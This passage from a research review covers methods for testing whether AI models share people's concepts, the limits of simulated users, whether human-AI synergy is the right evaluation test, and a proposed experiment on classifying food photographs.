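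The method assumes that a model's uncertainty reflects how it organises concepts. It also needs an agreed hierarchy, which may not match any one person's. Someone who thinks of smoothies as desserts would need a different hierarchy from someone who thinks of them as fruit. The human classification used for comparison can also be wrong. Four medical experts used the method on a clinical dataset and found that the dataset's classification of diseases didn't always follow the World Health Organization's standards.

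The third approach compares the model's internal representations with human judgments. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, did this in three steps:

1. They gave a language model sentences that contained a concept, such as "cat", and sentences that didn't.
2. They identified the "expert neurons", whose activity distinguished the two sets of sentences better than a chosen threshold.
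3. They measured how much the expert neurons for different concepts overlapped, and compared the overlap with people's ratings of how similar the concepts were.

For the largest of three Pythia models, the correlation was 0.79, close to the 0.84 between people. Comparing the model's representations of single words, a more common method, gave at most 0.25. Two measures of the same model's internal representations can therefore lead to very different conclusions about how human-like it is.

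Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, had Llama 3 70B work out words from their descriptions and used its internal representations to predict human judgments. The representations correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings. They were also used to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, and their accuracy was 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. The study compared this accuracy with a ceiling based on how consistently people answered, and a test of one person's concept should make a similar comparison.

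Both studies used pooled human judgments, so they don't show whether a model shares an individual's concept. Knowing that a model represents granola as similar to muesli also doesn't tell researchers whether it would classify either as healthy. Internal measures require access to a model's internals, which companies often don't provide. They may help explain why an AI misclassifies something, but they can't replace a test of its answers.

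None of the three kinds of agreement is the same as accuracy. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people, but this doesn't show that the models were right. Consistency isn't accuracy either, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), GPT-4o was more consistent than a human annotator when both labelled the same news articles twice. It scored 0.93 and the person about 0.80, where 1 is perfect consistency.

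### Who takes part

Many studies of concept alignment are too small to detect the improvements they look for. An experiment with two groups needs about 64 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (g) of 0.5, and about 390 in each for a g of 0.2. The Agile Deliberation study had nine participants, which was enough to reveal problems with the tool but too few to estimate its benefit reliably. Testing the same people before and after usually requires fewer participants, because differences between people matter less.

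Self-selection is a problem when people can choose whether to use a feature. In the concept bottleneck studies, those who used the controls may have been more motivated or already doubtful of the AI's answer. The main analysis should therefore include everyone who had access to the controls, whether or not they used them.

Crowd workers are easy to recruit but may not behave as other people would. Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowd workers may be especially open to an AI's suggestions, and that experts or people with a connection to the material might resist more. Crowd workers may also have no real interest in the concept. Someone paid a small amount to sort pictures of healthy food may accept a definition that they would reject for their own collection.

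### Simulated users

Some researchers replace people with language models because these simulated users are cheap and always available. Some of the question-asking systems described earlier were trained or tested this way. The evidence from 2026 suggests that simulated users can be useful for early tests but are unreliable substitutes for people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. Both groups used the same AI agent, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

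The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. They tended to provide all the details at once and rarely expressed frustration. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably. On a 0-to-100 index of overall similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. Asking one model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

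Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Testing with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least realistic as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test that relied on them could miss problems that affect some groups more than others.

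Simulated users are also bad at predicting when people will rely on an AI, which matters for measuring synergy. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulator's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

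A simulator could still be useful if it correctly predicted how reliance differs between situations, such as between law and mathematics questions. But the best simulator's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. That is worse than assuming no differences, which would have been off by 4.6 points, or repeating the experiment with people, which would have been off by about 3.5. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

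In studies of concept alignment, simulated users could bias results in either direction. One that gives every detail unprompted makes clarifying questions look unnecessary, while one that always has a consistent answer ready makes them look more effective than they are. A simulator that works from a fixed description also can't show how a person's concept changes. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the same system still does better.

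### Is synergy the right test?

Ferrario and colleagues argue that finding synergy, even in an experiment that avoids all these problems, isn't enough to judge a human-AI combination. One can calculate synergy only after learning the right answers, and it may disappear when the model or people's habits change. It also compares only accuracy, so a pair could be more accurate overall than either member alone while making more errors for one group of patients or exhausting the person who checks the answers.

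A reliable combination can also fail the test. If an AI makes no errors, a person who always accepts its answers will always be right, but the pair can't beat the AI alone. In another of their examples, a forensic examiner uses a tool to compare voices. The examiner and the tool are both accurate and usually agree, so combining them adds little accuracy, and every extra check takes scarce time and needs documentation that will stand up in court. The lab can reasonably welcome synergy when it occurs without trying to maximise it.

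Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of synergy as one piece of evidence that a combination is reliable, alongside such things as training and monitoring. They also propose subtracting the cost of the interaction from the gain:

net gain = Δ − λ × cost

Here Δ is the reduction in error rate compared with the better member alone, and λ is the smallest reduction that would justify one unit of effort. Suppose the better member gets 15% of 1,000 photographs wrong and the pair gets 12% wrong after ten hours of checking, so Δ is 0.03. If each hour must reduce the error rate by at least 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, λ is 0.002 and the net gain is 0.03 − 10 × 0.002 = 0.01. If each hour must reduce it by at least 0.5 points, λ is 0.005 and the net gain is −0.02, so the synergy doesn't justify the ten hours.

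Choosing λ is difficult. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that hospitals might set it high because interaction is expensive there. But preventing a wrong diagnosis is worth far more than preventing a misplaced photograph, which is a reason to set it low.

The objection that synergy is retrospective applies to every measure of accuracy, including the AI's accuracy alone, so it isn't a particular weakness of synergy. It is a reason to retest after a model update and to run longer tests. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on complementarity has looked at single points in time, although people's reliance on an AI changes with experience. A programmer may trust an assistant at first, check everything after a few bad suggestions, and relax again after a period of reliable ones. A one-hour experiment would capture only part of this.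 Vaccaro and colleagues add that their averages don't show how working with AI affects people's learning or skills in the long run.

The objection about costs and other benefits is stronger, since a yes-or-no test leaves out information people need to make a decision. That is a reason to report more, but not to drop the comparison with the AI alone. If a person's involvement is optional and the pair doesn't beat the AI, some other benefit has to justify the person's time, such as accountability or catching rare but serious errors, and the experimenter should measure that benefit directly.

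### One experiment for both questions

A single experiment could test both whether a system produces synergy and whether human input improves its concept alignment. It would need a factual question and a personal one about the same kind of photographs, such as photographs of food. The factual question could be whether a dish has more than 600 calories, with the answer calculated from its recipe, and the personal question could be whether the participant considers the dish healthy.

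The experiment could work as follows:

1. **Recruitment:** About 130 people who want a collection of healthy-food pictures for their own use take part. The experimenter assigns them at random to two equal groups.
2. **Early labels:** Everyone labels 200 test photographs as healthy or not, without AI. A few days later, they label 40 of them again, which gives an estimate of their slips.
3. **Teaching:** One group spends an hour teaching the AI their concept. The other spends an hour looking at the same kinds of pictures and writing a definition without AI. The experimenter saves each AI before and after the teaching, along with a version that elaborates the person's first description on its own.
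4. **Calorie test:** Everyone answers the calorie question for 200 new photographs, the first group with the AI's help and the second group alone. The AI also answers alone, with a prompt that the experimenter has refined on other photographs. The experimenter records every answer and the time it took.
5. **Late labels:** Everyone labels the original test photographs for healthiness again straight after the calorie test and four weeks later, with the AI's answers hidden.

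The calorie test shows synergy if the first group is more accurate than both the second group and the AI alone. The time records show how much time any gain took.

To measure concept alignment, the experimenter scores every saved version of each AI against its teacher's three sets of labels and against another participant's labels. The clearest evidence of learning would be a taught AI that beats both untaught versions on the early labels, which it could not have influenced, and on the labels from four weeks later. It should also match its own teacher better than it matches the other participant.

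If the taught AI does better only on the late labels, comparing the two groups can help explain why. If the second group's labels moved in the same direction without AI, the first group may have refined their concept by looking at pictures, and the AI may have learned the refined version. If only the first group's labels moved, and they moved towards the AI's original answers, that group probably adopted some of the AI's concept.

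The extra labels would take little time. At the pace of the volunteers in the Agile Modeling study, each person could label 200 photographs three times in less than 20 minutes. Getting people to come back after four weeks would probably be harder.
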